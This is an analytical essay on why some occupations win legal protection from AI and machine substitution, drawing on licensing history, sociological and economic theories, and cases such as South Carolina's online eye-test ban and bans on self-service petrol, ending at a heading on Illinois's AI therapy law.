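# Which Occupations Win Legal Protection from AI Substitution, and Why

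## What legal protection from AI is, and the rival explanations for it

In June 2026 Rhode Island guaranteed shoppers at least one staffed supermarket checkout for every three self-checkout machines in operation. A few weeks earlier Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, refused for the second year running to require a qualified driver in driverless trucks.

Most people would probably have expected truck drivers to win protection and cashiers to lose, because a truck driver's mistake can kill, while a cashier's usually costs someone a few dollars. Rhode Island's rule is the first of its kind in any American state, according to the employment law firm Littler. The Colorado bill had wide bipartisan support, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported, but Polis objected that it would keep the state from using technology that could make its roads safer.

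Legal protection from AI is a statute, regulation, court ruling or enforceable contract term that keeps some work, decision, title or share of jobs for human workers. It guards against substitution, meaning the use of AI or another machine to do work that people in an occupation were paid to do. The definition covers machines with little AI, such as self-checkouts, because they raise the same legal question. Since 2025 therapists, doctors, lawyers, actors and others have won some form of protection, while other exposed occupations have sought it and failed, or have no law specific to them. Sociologists and economists were debating why some occupations win the state's support long before chatbots became a concern, and their theories supply most of the candidate explanations.

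### Forms of protection

Licensing shuts machines out most completely. A licence is government permission that a person must have to do the work lawfully, and software cannot qualify for one. Will Rinehart's *Human-by-Law* (2026), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, says around a fifth of jobs require formal certification. Licensing can reach widely. A federal court upheld North Carolina's restriction on drone operators because their maps and models amounted to surveying, which the state reserves for licensed surveyors.

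A human-decision rule allows AI to assist but requires a person to make or approve the decision. Seven American states passed such laws for insurance coverage and reimbursement in the year before Rinehart wrote. A staffing mandate requires a person to be present or sets a number of workers per machine. For instance, American freight trains must carry a crew of two, while European countries have reduced theirs to one.

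The remaining forms of protection let AI do the work. A consent right lets people refuse AI's use of their voice, likeness or work, or be paid for it. The contract that the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA won after its 2023 strike gives film performers such a right over digital replicas of themselves. Title protection bars unlicensed people and products from using a professional title or implying that they are licensed. California's Assembly Bill 489, a 2025 law, extends this ban to AI products presented as licensed health professionals.

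Notice of layoffs is the last and weakest measure. California's Senate Bill 951, signed on 30 September 2026, requires employers to say in their advance warnings of mass layoffs when AI or other automated technology is the cause. It leaves the 60-day notice period, the size thresholds and the penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Strictly, a notice rule falls outside the definition of protection because it keeps no work for anyone, but it matters because it may be all that workers with no other protection get. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, counts three states with disclosure rules, in a year when employers had cited AI for 142,393 American job cuts by the end of November, up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025.

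Rinehart instead sorts the rules by the role that a person must fill: who may act, who must be present, who decides, who controls the machine and who bears responsibility. Licences settle who may act, and human-decision rules settle who decides. Staffing mandates cover both presence and control. Airline pilots, for example, must sit in the cockpit even when automated systems do most of the flying. None of the forms above matches responsibility neatly, but some rules do assign it. Corporate officers must certify regulatory filings, and a broker-dealer must supervise its trading algorithms, whatever produced the underlying work. Consent rights, title protection and layoff notices are not on Rinehart's list, and they reserve no role for a person. A studio that has paid for a replica may use it, and a chatbot may discuss symptoms as long as it does not present itself as a nurse.

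### Why a protected role can lose jobs

Suppose a law says that a doctor must approve every refusal of an insurance claim. The number of doctors the insurer needs is N = Q × t / H, where Q is the number of refusals in a year, t is the minutes a doctor spends on each, and H is the minutes in a doctor's working year. With 60,000 refusals, 20 minutes each and 100,000 working minutes, the insurer needs twelve doctors. If AI summarises the file and drafts the reasons, so that the doctor needs only three minutes, N falls to 1.8 and the insurer can comply with the same law with two doctors. The insurer will keep needing as many doctors only if Q grows as fast as t shrinks, or if the law also sets a minimum for t.

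This is why ranking rules by how firmly they exclude machines gives a different order from ranking them by how many jobs they save. A human-decision rule ranks near the top for excluding machines but may save few jobs, because one manager can confirm many dismissals. California's Senate Bill 947, enacted on the same day as the layoff-notice law, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that when an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision with supporting information.

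A staffing mandate ties jobs to machines, but only at the ratio the legislature picks. The ratio in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Assembly approves President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits* (2026) is one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts operating. A supermarket with twelve staffed lanes could convert nine to self-checkout and still comply.

People who keep a protected role may do rather well. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that a licence still binds after AI has started to produce much of the licensed work. A patient still needs a physician to prescribe, for example, even if a model has sorted the possible diagnoses. On this account, the limited supply of licence-holders keeps the price up while the cost of the work collapses, and the holders keep the difference. The claim about price is less secure than the rest,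 because limiting the number of licence-holders does not limit how much work each can do. If AI lets each lawyer handle five times as many contracts, lawyers competing for clients would drive the price down unless something else prevented it, such as limits on advertising or a rule that slows the work. Whether or not the price falls, the number of licences would be a poor guide to how many people still make a living in the occupation.

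### Abbott: professions compete for work

*The System of Professions* (1988), by the sociologist Andrew Abbott, is still the most useful account of how occupations gain and lose work. Earlier sociologists had mostly studied how professions organise themselves through schools, associations and codes of ethics, but Abbott started from the work they do. He defined professions as "exclusive occupational groups applying somewhat abstract knowledge to particular cases" (quoted in Carrigan, *Generative AI and the threat to the academic profession*). He called the recognised link between a profession and its work its jurisdiction.

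Abbott divided professional work into three acts. Diagnosis classifies a client's unclear problem as a recognised type, treatment applies a remedy, and inference is the reasoning that links the two when the connection is not obvious. A doctor hardly needs inference when a test for a throat infection comes back positive, because the antibiotic follows, but does need it when a patient has not responded to two drugs.

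How much inference a job involves affects how safe it is. In *Generative AI, the threat of automation and the treatment/diagnosis link*, Carrigan draws on Abbott to explain that when a diagnosis leads automatically to a treatment, outsiders can demand that someone cheaper do the work. But a profession that refuses all routine cannot show that its methods solve anything, which weakens its claim to the work. Professions used to manage this by keeping the diagnosis and handing routine treatment to subordinates, but Carrigan worries that generative AI can do both. Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between older and newer tools in *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms*. Older tools picked out suspicious transactions for an accountant or break clauses for a lawyer, and the professional interpreted them. Newer tools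 write the analysis and the advice, and lay people can use them without a professional.

Professions also have to claim work to keep it, and Abbott wrote that they do so in the workplace, in public opinion and in the law. *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History* (Nnona, 2006) uses his theory to analyse a contest between American lawyers and accountants that shows how the three interact. The large accounting firms wanted partnerships in which lawyers and non-lawyers shared fees. They had already made headway in Europe, partly where the rules were unclear, and American advocates cited that success as a sign of what was coming. In July 2000 a commission of the American Bar Association recommended changing the rules, but the association's House of Delegates rejected the change. State bar committees continued to consider the idea, and by June 2001 those of twelve jurisdictions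 had approved it. Then the Enron scandal wrecked the accountants' reputation. By April 2003 only seven jurisdictions were still taking steps towards approval, and twenty-five states had rejected the idea. The accountants lost in law largely because they had lost public trust.

Abbott also argued that professions form one connected system. When one gains or abandons a task, neighbouring professions adjust, and a new technology can create work that no profession controls, for which several then compete. Each dispute ends in a settlement, and *Future of professional work* (Sako, Qian and Attolini, 2022) sets out the types. Abbott had human rivals in mind, so applying his theory to competition from machines extends it.

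- **Full control.** The profession keeps the whole task. With a machine as the rival, this means a ban on its use, or at least on its use for the central work. California has moved that way for lawyers: the governor's office, in *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), announced a law that bars them from handing core legal work such as drafting briefs to AI.
- **Subordination.** A lesser group does the task under the profession's supervision, as paralegals do for lawyers. The machine drafts and the professional signs, which is a human-decision rule. The risk is that supervision becomes a formality. English solicitors once left most conveyancing, their main monopoly, to clerks whom they supervised very loosely.
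- **Division of labour.** Each side takes a part, as accountants and lawyers did with tax. An insurer's software might approve straightforward claims while doctors decide the doubtful ones. The human share then depends on who defines "doubtful", and on how often the definition changes.
- **Advisory control.** One side decides and the other advises, as the clergy have done in relation to medicine and psychiatry. California's September 2026 package puts AI in the adviser's seat by guaranteeing that clinicians may use their own judgement when they work with AI tools. An occupation with less power could end up as the adviser, free to comment on what the system has decided.

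Abbott also allowed for client differentiation, in which rival groups serve different customers. Physicians once treated the upper class, surgeons the middle class and apothecaries the poor. In a modern version, people who can pay would see human therapists and everyone else would use chatbots. This needs no law and may happen if a legislature does nothing.

There is some evidence that a profession's legal strength affects which settlement it chooses. Sako and colleagues used online job advertisements from 2014 to 2020 to examine who employers wanted for new digital tasks in legal work. Lawyers had tighter control in the United States than in Britain, and in traditional British law firms than in firms with a newer, looser ownership structure. The digital tasks tended to go to lawyers or their paralegals where control was tighter, while employers turned more to outside specialists such as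 data scientists where it was looser. But the advertisements predate ChatGPT and record only what employers asked for. They are evidence about how people divided work created by machines, and weak evidence about machines that do lawyers' own work.

Abbott's theory is harder to apply to AI in one respect. A machine has no association and cannot lobby, so the rival in the legislature is the company that sells it or the employer that wants to buy it, and these are often better funded than any competing profession. The theory also doesn't offer much of a forecast. *The system of professions*, an article on librarians and other information workers that shares the title of Abbott's book, acknowledges that prediction is tempting but calls the full theory "baroque", with a great many variables to compare. Abbott's theory describes well what a settlement is, but theories with fewer variables are more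 helpful for explaining why one occupation gets full control and another gets nothing.

### Closure: keeping competitors out

The German sociologist Max Weber observed that when competition for a livelihood grows, one group of competitors will often use a visible feature of the others, such as their origin, language or lack of a diploma, as grounds for excluding them. Sociologists call it closure when a group restricts access to work and rewards to its own members. Not being human is a highly visible feature, and workers could use it to exclude AI in the same way.

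Later writers explained which groups achieve social closure and how. Frank Parkin, in *Marxism and Class Theory* (1979), distinguished exclusion, in which a privileged group uses credentials and law to keep others down, from usurpation, in which a lower group takes some of the privileges of those above it through strikes and other collective pressure. Magali Sarfatti Larson, in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), described a "professional project", in which a group with scarce knowledge standardises its training, persuades the state to recognise it and turns the knowledge into income and social standing. Eliot Freidson saw the gain as autonomy, the right of doctors to decide what medical work is and to judge whether colleagues have done it well. Mike Saks, quoted by Sako and colleagues, summarises the idea as "exclusionary social closure in the marketplace sanctioned by the state".

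Parkin's distinction suggests that credentials affect the form protection takes. Professions that already exclude people by credential can extend that barrier to software, often without a new statute. Workers without credentials have to win concessions from an employer or a legislature, probably in the form of staffing ratios, contract terms or notice periods. If so, counting only new AI laws will understate how well the established professions have done.

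### Is the rule for the client or for the worker?

Closure theorists are suspicious of professions, but an older tradition is not. Smyth's *What is a Profession?* contrasts the Weberian account with a functionalist one, which goes back to Émile Durkheim and holds that independent professions serve the public interest. Economists have a similar disagreement.

The public-interest theory says that governments regulate occupations because unregulated work harms people who cannot judge its quality. Hayne Leland gave it a formal basis in "Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing" (1979). Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are equal numbers of poor, middling and good therapists. Their sessions are worth $50, $100 and $150 to a client, and they could earn $30, $70 and $120 for the same hour in other work. Clients cannot tell them apart, so they will pay only the average value, $100. At that price the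 good therapists leave, and the average falls to $75. For every three therapists, one of each type, the market now produces a gain over their other work of $50, with $20 from the poor one and $30 from the middling one. If a licensing exam keeps out the poor therapists instead, the average rises to $125, the good ones stay and the gain is $60, so the restriction leaves people better off overall.

The middling therapists have gained most. Their price has risen from $75 to $125, and they would have welcomed the exam even if it had helped no one else. The private-interest theory is that occupations win regulation because their organised members gain from less competition. George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that an industry will generally seek and shape regulation for its own benefit, because the state can do things for it that no private party can, such as giving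 it money, fixing prices, blocking new entrants and suppressing substitutes. He gave the example of butter producers, who would like to see margarine suppressed. Each member of an industry stands to gain a lot, so they organise, while each customer loses too little to bother. Leland saw this danger too, and thought a profession that sets its own standard is more likely to set it too high than too low.

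The public-interest theory justifies less protection from AI than people who invoke it tend to admit. It supports a minimum standard of quality, but it supports requiring a human provider only if nobody can reliably test the software or make anyone pay for its errors. It also does not fit obvious dangers to third parties, such as a truck hitting a car. Those dangers call for safety rules and liability, and they justify requiring a driver only if the driver makes the truck safer. Polis objected on these grounds in Colorado.

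### Four explanations and how to test them

From these theories, and from one source outside them, come four explanations of who wins protection.

The harm explanation is a testable form of the public-interest theory, and the organisation explanation combines the private-interest theory with Parkin's idea of usurpation. The status explanation draws on closure theory and on Abbott, who remarked that any occupation can get a licence, as beauticians have, but that abstract knowledge lets a group redefine its problems and keep out intruders. Legislators may also defer to people with long educations. Moral objection, which comes from outside these theories, is the view that AI should not do a job even if it does it better and more cheaply. Many people may feel this way about comforting the dying.

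| Explanation | Who should win | How to measure it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Occupations whose errors do grave damage, above all where clients cannot judge quality | Ratings of the consequences of error in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations | Protection for low-risk work, or refusal for dangerous work where human control is safer |
| Status | Occupations with high prestige, education and pay | Prestige surveys, years of schooling, earnings | Low-status winners, or high-status occupations that ask and fail |
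| Organisation | Occupations with strong unions, associations or licensing boards, and weak opponents | Share of workers who are members, lobbying money, who drafted and sponsored the bill | Protection that nobody in the occupation campaigned for |
| Moral objection | Occupations whose work people think a machine ought not to do | Surveys that ask about a job on the assumption that AI does it better and more cheaply | Protection for work that the public would happily automate |

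Each of these measures is imperfect. O*NET rates how serious a human worker's mistakes would be, but a legislature needs to know how much better or worse a machine would do. An occupation can score very high on the scale and still have no public-interest case for a human if the machine has fewer accidents. Prestige is hard to separate from harm, since people admire surgeons partly because lives depend on them. A measure of organisation has to include the groups opposing protection. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored both the dismissal bill and the layoff-notice bill, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed them over compliance costs and penalties. The unions won a human check on dismissals and a line in layoff notices, but a simple count of victories would miss that neither stops an employer from replacing anyone. Moral objection is hard to measure because a respondent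 who says that no machine should be a therapist may just not believe the premise that it would do the job better.

The larger difficulty is that the explanations usually predict the same outcome. Doctors do dangerous work that patients cannot assess, have great prestige, belong to powerful associations and deal with matters people feel strongly about. Each of these four traits predicts that doctors will be protected, so their protection is weak evidence for any one explanation. Occupations with only some of the traits are more useful. Truck drivers can do serious harm but have modest status. Cashiers can do little harm and have low status, but in some states their unions have allies in the legislature. An occupation with high status and little organisation would be just as informative, as would one whose members received protection without ever asking for it.

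The wording of a rule can also help show which explanation applies. A legislature worried about harm should accept a rule that lapses or allows exceptions once a machine proves safe. The vetoed Colorado bill partly fits this pattern. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles*, the driver requirement would have expired in September 2031, after a report by the chief of the state patrol on its effects on safety. A rule written to benefit workers would more likely have no end date and specify numbers of people or machines. Moral objections should produce rules about the part of the job the public sees and leave AI free to handle scheduling and invoices. These are tendencies at best, since lobbyists can copy the language of safety and sincere safety campaigners can forget to include an expiry date.

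Occupations that failed to win protection need as much attention as those that won it. Someone who studied only the protected occupations would find plenty of danger, prestige, lobbying and moral feeling among them, but could not tell whether the unprotected ones had just as much. The kind of failure also matters. A bill may die in committee, a governor may veto it after both parties have voted for it, or nobody may ever draft one. Each reveals a different weakness, and the last is often a sign that an occupation had no organisation to draft a bill.

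## How occupations won licences and resisted machines before AI

American states began passing modern licensing laws in the late nineteenth century, so they have a far longer record of protecting occupations from human competitors than from AI. The record includes occupations for which the four explanations make different predictions. Barbers need a licence in every state, although a bad haircut does little lasting harm, while economists need none despite years of study.

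*The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, a working paper by Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025, revised June 2026), follows more than 250 occupations in 48 states from 1870 to 2020. Nicholas Carollo dated each rule from the text of the laws, and the occupations in his database account for over 90% of the country's regulated jobs. The database separates licences from two weaker rules, certification and registration. Certification, a form of title protection, reserves a job title but lets anyone do the work. Registration only requires workers to notify the state.

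Licensed occupations employed about 6% of American workers in 1950 and more than 20% in 2020. Without new licensing laws after 1950, growth in the occupations that already had licences would have raised the share to about 12%. States later replaced more than half of their weaker certification and registration rules with licences. Today's rules on chatbots' use of professional titles may also be a first step towards stricter ones.

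### Risky work usually comes first

To test whether harm explains licensing, the team built three scores from O*NET. Criticality combines the consequences of error with how often workers make decisions and how freely they make them. Interpersonal interaction covers caring for people, serving the public and physical closeness. Complexity draws on 35 descriptors of skills that are hard to learn, because the team reasoned that customers struggle to judge such work. Each score is measured in standard deviations from the average. Surgeons score 2.35 on criticality, plumbers 0.11 and barbers −0.30.

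These scores could mislead, because holding a licence may lead workers to describe their jobs as riskier, and because O*NET describes recent jobs, not those of 1900. The team therefore trained a statistical model to predict the scores from written descriptions of each occupation's tasks, then applied it to the government's job dictionaries of 1939 and 1977.

In 2020, an occupation one standard deviation higher on criticality or complexity was about 7 percentage points more likely to have some form of regulation in a given state. The difference for interaction was 9 points. The differences for criticality and complexity were smaller but still clear among occupations within the same broad group, such as the building trades. Together, the three scores account for nearly half of the variation between occupations in how many workers report holding a licence. States tended to license work that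 was both risky and complex, certify work that was complex but not risky, and register work that was risky but simple. This is roughly what we would expect if legislators were trying to protect the public.

Lawyers, pharmacists and physicians, all high scorers, were among the first occupations that states regulated. Over the next half-century, states began regulating less dangerous work, including hairdressing and manicuring. By 1950, the newly regulated occupations were somewhat simpler than the typical job and no riskier.

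The harm scores also partly measure status. Criticality includes the freedom to make decisions, which higher-status workers tend to have more of, and complexity tends to rise with years of education. Interaction is less tied to status, since barbers score 1.62 on it, and it has the largest effect of the three.

### A politician's calculation

Carollo and colleagues explain these patterns with a model that Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman first built for trade policy. A politician chooses how much training a licence should require. The politician wants support from professional associations but also gives some weight to the welfare of everyone in the state. The more an association's members would gain, the more support it offers. The politician therefore counts the gains of organised workers twice, once as part of public welfare and once as support.

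Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state is considering three licences for chimney sweeps. The light licence requires 100 hours of training, which improves the work enough for customers to gain despite higher prices. The heavy licence requires 500 hours, which adds little safety and keeps many people out of the trade. The empty licence requires a course that teaches nothing useful. Under all three, existing sweeps are exempt from the training and benefit from the higher prices. The politician gives public welfare a weight of 1. Figures are in millions of dollars a year.

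| Licence | Gain to existing sweeps | Gain to everyone else | Total | Politician's score, no association | Politician's score, with association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Heavy | 5 | −3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Empty | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If the sweeps have no association, the politician picks the light licence, which is best for the state. Once they organise, the heavy licence scores highest, and even the empty one scores higher than doing nothing. A politician who gave public welfare a weight above 3 would still pick the light licence.

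The model also requires licence fees to cover the cost of enforcement. If a licensing board costs $600,000 a year, a state with 6,000 sweeps can fund it by charging each one $100, but a state with 300 would have to charge each one $2,000. Small markets should therefore get licences later, or never.

In this model, danger helps an occupation win a licence even when the politician cares only about support. Customers will pay more for training that makes the work safer, so an association gains more from a licence that requires such training and lobbies harder for it. This makes public-interest and private-interest theories harder to tell apart, because dangerous occupations could win licences even if no legislator was thinking about danger. Consumers have rarely organised to campaign for these laws.

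### New rivals and new associations

Carollo and colleagues used an event-history model, which follows each occupation in each state year by year until the state regulates it, to estimate what made regulation more likely. Before 1940 the chance of regulation averaged 1.9% a year. They estimated that doubling the number of people in the occupation raised the chance by 0.66 percentage points, which fits the idea that small markets struggle to pay for a regulatory board. The chance rose by 2.76 points if every neighbouring state already regulated the occupation.

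Size mattered less in later decades, and party politics mattered more. From 1980 to 2020, the average chance of regulation was about 1% a year. Full Democratic control of a state raised it by 0.18 percentage points, and full Republican control lowered it by 0.27. States with more unionised workforces were slightly less likely to regulate a new occupation, so the general strength of organised labour is a poor measure of how well a particular occupation is organised.

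The federal government also required states to license commercial drivers and nursing assistants in long-term care if they did not already do so. Neither occupation has high status. The new rules contributed to the rapid growth of licensing in the 1980s.

Under the private-interest theory, workers will seek a licence when new competitors arrive. Directly comparing immigration with licensing could mislead, because immigrants may avoid states that shut them out. The team therefore predicted where immigrants would have gone. They distributed the arrivals from each European country across states according to where earlier migrants from that country had settled, then across occupations according to the jobs that the country's migrants held in other states.

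Between 1870 and 1940, one extra predicted immigrant for every native worker in an occupation, arriving within five years, raised the chance of regulation by about 11 percentage points and the chance of licensing by 13. An inflow of that size would be enormous, so ordinary inflows must have had much smaller effects. When arrivals are counted over ten years, the estimates drop to about 2 points for regulation and 3 for licensing. Predicted inflows also matched actual ones less closely once a state had regulated the occupation, which suggests that the rules kept some immigrants out. Many of the laws required American citizenship or English.

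This is the study's closest parallel to the arrival of a cheap new rival such as AI, but it is imperfect because an immigrant could in time learn English and pass the exam.

The evidence on organisation is stronger. The team found the founding dates of 411 state associations in nine occupations: accountants, architects, civil engineers, dentists, lawyers, nurses, pharmacists, physicians and estate agents. They compared states where an association had formed with states where the same occupation did not yet have one. Within five years of an association's founding, the chance that the state regulated the occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2022) had put the rise at about 15 points in a preliminary draft with the same title. Because the comparison is between states, an occupation's general danger or prestige cannot explain the result.

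The timing fits the associations' aims. In 1906 a Maryland nurses' association reported that state registration had been the main early aim of all the nurses' societies and twelve of twenty-one had achieved it. The effect depended on whether the association wanted licensing. It was largest for accountants, nurses and pharmacists. The team found no effect for civil engineers, whose national society had at first opposed licensing and worked to defeat bills in several states.

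The team dated the founding of national associations in 61 occupations and found no such jump. New state laws became gradually more common around the time a national body formed. State legislatures write most licensing laws, so a national headquarters may matter less than a local chapter whose members can visit their own representatives.

Nurses in one state may have founded an association because a bill already looked winnable there, in which case the association was partly a sign that regulation was already likely. The team found no rise in regulation in the years before a founding, which makes this less likely but cannot rule it out, because interest in regulation could have surged in the same year. The study gives good evidence that organisation helped accountants and nurses, but because the nine occupations are mostly prestigious, it gives much weaker evidence that organisation would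 help cashiers as much.

### Other tests, and the trouble with status

In a cruder test in his 1971 article, George Stigler compared when states first licensed various occupations with each occupation's size and concentration in cities. He found only modest support for the view that larger, more concentrated groups win licences sooner. He also noted that members of licensed occupations worked for businesses less often than other professionals did, and that employers have reason to oppose licensing. Dentists in private practice have a large advantage because they have no employer who would like to replace them.

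Marc Law and Sukkoo Kim took the opposing view in 2005. They studied eleven occupations in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and concluded that licensing looked more like a response to customers who could not judge specialised work than like capture by the professions. Their evidence is largely consistent with the newer study's for the early period, when the riskiest and most complex occupations were getting licensing laws. The disagreement is partly about whether licensing can both protect customers and enrich members, and the model above suggests that it can.

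The risk of harm cannot explain why American states differ so much in which jobs they regulate, because most work is about equally dangerous in every state. OECD's *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024) cites an older count in which more than 1,100 jobs were regulated in at least one state, but fewer than 60 in all of them. It also reports a view among economists that the evidence for the political power of local occupations was limited and dated. The figures on state associations help to fill that gap.

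Some of this evidence suggests that status explains licensing less well than harm or organisation does. *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries*, a study from the free-market Mercatus Center, measured regulatory restrictions by state and occupation from 2017 to 2022. Restrictions had nearly tripled since 2019, with the increases concentrated in lower-wage occupations. If legislators mainly rewarded prestige, restrictions should have grown most in higher-paid occupations. A 10% rise in restrictions was associated with 3.3% higher wages and 4.4% lower employment, mostly in low-wage jobs, so workers who kept their jobs did gain somewhat.

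A defender of the status explanation can reasonably reply that doctors and lawyers already had strict rules and little left to ask for, so an occupation's existing protection is a better measure of its standing than growth from a low base. That does not explain why barbers need a licence and economists do not. Prestige may help an occupation that asks for a licence, but it isn't required, and it doesn't help occupations that never ask.

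### Licences rarely go away

Fewer than 5% of the rules in Carollo's database were permanently repealed, and legislatures directly repealed only a fraction of those. Courts struck down some, and others lapsed under built-in expiry dates. Many repeals came after the occupation had nearly disappeared, as with horseshoers and ore assayers.

Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, searched forty years of state records and found only eight cases of an occupation losing its licence requirement. Virginia had four naturopaths, who practise a form of alternative medicine, when it stopped licensing them in 1972. Minnesota had fewer than 100 watchmakers when it stopped licensing them in 1983. Colorado accounts for three of the eight cases: funeral directors, private investigators and egg candlers, who hold eggs up to a light to check their quality. Courts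 ended two of the licences, those of Colorado's private investigators and Alabama's interior designers. Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983 but resumed in 2013.

Thornton and Timmons blame the persistence of licences on lobbying by licence-holders and the cost of the reviews that some states hold to decide whether a licence should continue. By contrast, American workers or employers filed more than 700 petitions a year to remove a union between 2001 and 2010. About half led to a vote, and unions lost around 60% of those votes, or more than 200 a year. Protection through a licence is therefore likely to last much longer than protection through a union contract.

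### Optometrists against the online eye test

Licences were meant to keep out unqualified people, but machines that measure eyesight or sell petrol raised a different problem. In 2014 Opternative, now called Visibly, began offering an online eye test in South Carolina. Customers stood ten feet from a computer screen and answered questions about what they saw. For $35 they could send the results to an optometrist or ophthalmologist licensed in their state, who decided whether to write a prescription. Only people aged 18 to 55 who already had a prescription could take the test.

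A licensed doctor approved every prescription, so the test met what would now count as a human-decision rule. Optometrists objected that patients no longer came in. The South Carolina Optometric Physicians Association lobbied for a law that bars prescriptions based solely on the eye's focusing error or generated by automated equipment that measures it. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed the bill in 2016, saying it used health mandates "to stifle competition for the benefit of a single industry". Legislators overrode the veto by 98 to 1 in the House and 39 to 3 in the Senate, and the company stopped offering the test in the state.

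The alleged harm was that customers would miss a full examination. According to FindLaw's *Opternative, Inc. v. South Carolina Board of Medical Examiners*, two eye specialists gave evidence that an in-person examination can detect glaucoma, diabetes and high blood pressure, and that a badly fitted contact lens can scar the eye without symptoms. They also feared that people would mistake the online test for a complete check-up. But their statements also contained support for the other side, and the American Academy of Ophthalmology's policy held that an in-person examination is not always necessary before a prescription.

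Ophthalmologists, who are medical doctors with longer training, did not back the campaign in South Carolina. Kurt Heitman, speaking about the state's ophthalmologists' organisation, said in *SC Supreme Court upholds ban of online eye exams* (Holdman, 2026) that young, healthy people with glasses do not need to visit every year, and that it was hard to oppose wider access to care except to protect revenue. A lawyer for the company argued that optometrists feared losing the chance to sell glasses to patients in their offices. Kevin Campbell, who chairs the optometrists' association, replied that companies always say this in court and that an examination in person is the safest care. Whatever their motives, the optometrists who campaigned had less prestige than the ophthalmologists and more retail income at stake.

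Optometrists also appealed to regulators. The American Optometric Association complained to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the test could produce inaccurate prescriptions and had not gone through the usual approval for medical devices (American Optometric Association, 2016). Michigan had ordered the company to stop a week earlier, after the state's optometrists petitioned, according to the association's *AOA files expansive FDA complaint against Opternative*. The optometrists were right that the test lacked approval. The FDA sent a warning letter in October 2017, and in August 2019 a recall notice cited the lack of clearance and the company removed the test from its website, the association reported.

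The FDA cleared Visibly's vision test in August 2022, while several states were investigating the company's advertising. A later settlement with the states requires the company to tell customers that the test does not replace a full examination, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Settlement Prevents Visibly From Misrepresenting Effectiveness of Vision Tests*. South Carolina kept its ban, although the clearance and the settlement had addressed two of the main complaints, that the test lacked approval and that the company misled customers.

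The state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban in January 2026, by which time the test was available in 35 states. The judges did not decide whether the ban made anyone safer. Under the lenient standard that applied, the company had to disprove every conceivable justification for the ban, including protecting health. The court cited the speed of AI's development and said it was confident that legislators would keep the policy under review, but nothing in the law requires them to.

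### Who pumps the petrol

Self-service petrol is a case with much lower stakes and a less prestigious job. In January 1949 a station owner in Hackensack, New Jersey, let drivers fill their own tanks and cut his price from 22 cents a gallon to 19. His pumps had automatic shut-offs, and he kept fire extinguishers nearby. Competitors lost customers and went to their trade association, which lobbied the legislature for a ban, as its own representative told Michigan Public (2022). Governor Alfred Driscoll signed one that June. Rivals had already tried and failed to close the station by shooting at it, according to Islands' *Ever Wonder Why It's Illegal To Pump Your Own Gas*.

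The act's stated reason was "the fire hazards directly associated with dispensing fuel", as quoted by Daily Passport. Oregon followed in 1951, citing other dangers, such as drivers slipping on wet ground in the rainy season, according to Convenience Store News' *Oregon Lifts Ban on Self-Service Gas* (2023). Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) says the fear of fire may have been justified with the pumps of the time, and that campaigners in both states also spoke of protecting jobs. In New Jersey, though, station owners led the campaign because they wanted to stop a cheaper rival, so attendants owed their protection to their employers rather than to an organisation of their own.

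The safety argument for banning self-service gas pumps weakened as the pumps improved. Nearly half the states had such bans in the late 1960s, according to The Conversation's *Why Jersey girls and guys still don’t pump their own gas*. Safer pumps and card payment led most of them to reconsider, and by the early 1990s almost four in five US stations were self-service. For decades, only New Jersey and Oregon kept their bans.

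Oregon lifted its ban on self-service fuel in stages, first allowing it at night in counties of up to 40,000 people. By 2023 station owners were short of staff and struggled to keep attendants outdoors in wildfire smoke and extreme heat, and the state fire marshal had suspended the ban during dangerous heatwaves. A union representing workers at supermarket fuel stations predicted job losses and called the repeal bill a "blatant cash grab for large corporations", Fortune (2023) reported. Governor Tina Kotek asked for public comment, and only a narrow majority of the 5,000 people who wrote to her wanted the bill, according to The Chronicle's *Self-serve gasoline is now legal across Oregon*. She signed it in August 2023, despite worrying that stations would not keep enough staff.

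The union lost the ban, but the repeal came with a staffing mandate. Stations may make no more than half their pumps self-service, and those in the most populous counties must still employ an attendant, according to OPB's *Oregon Legislature passes bill allowing motorists to pump their own gas* (2023). Rhode Island's one-to-three ratio for checkouts is looser.

The New Jersey station owners who had pushed for the 1949 ban on self-service later wanted to reverse it, according to a New York Times report quoted by MasterResource, a free-market energy blog. Most stations now belong to independent operators, some of whom close off pumps because they cannot afford enough attendants. Private interest explains how the ban began but not why it has outlasted its sponsors' support. Habit and local pride may partly explain that, since many residents like staying in the car. State Senator Jon Bramnick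 introduced a bill to legalise self-service in May 2025, but the ban was still in force as of July 2026. *More Buc-ee's opening but not in NJ for this very dumb reason* (Deminski, 2026) blames the ban for keeping Buc-ee's, a Texas chain of giant travel stops, out of the state.

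## Psychotherapists: bans on AI therapy

Since 2025 American psychotherapists have persuaded several states to keep AI out of nearly all their work with clients, a broader restriction than the one South Carolina's optometrists won by using their licences to stop a machine from doing one of their tasks. Psychotherapists include psychologists, social workers, counsellors, and marriage and family therapists. They treat people mainly by talking to them, which chatbots can now do too, so they are more exposed to replacement by AI than health workers who examine patients or operate on them.

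### What the Illinois law bans and allows

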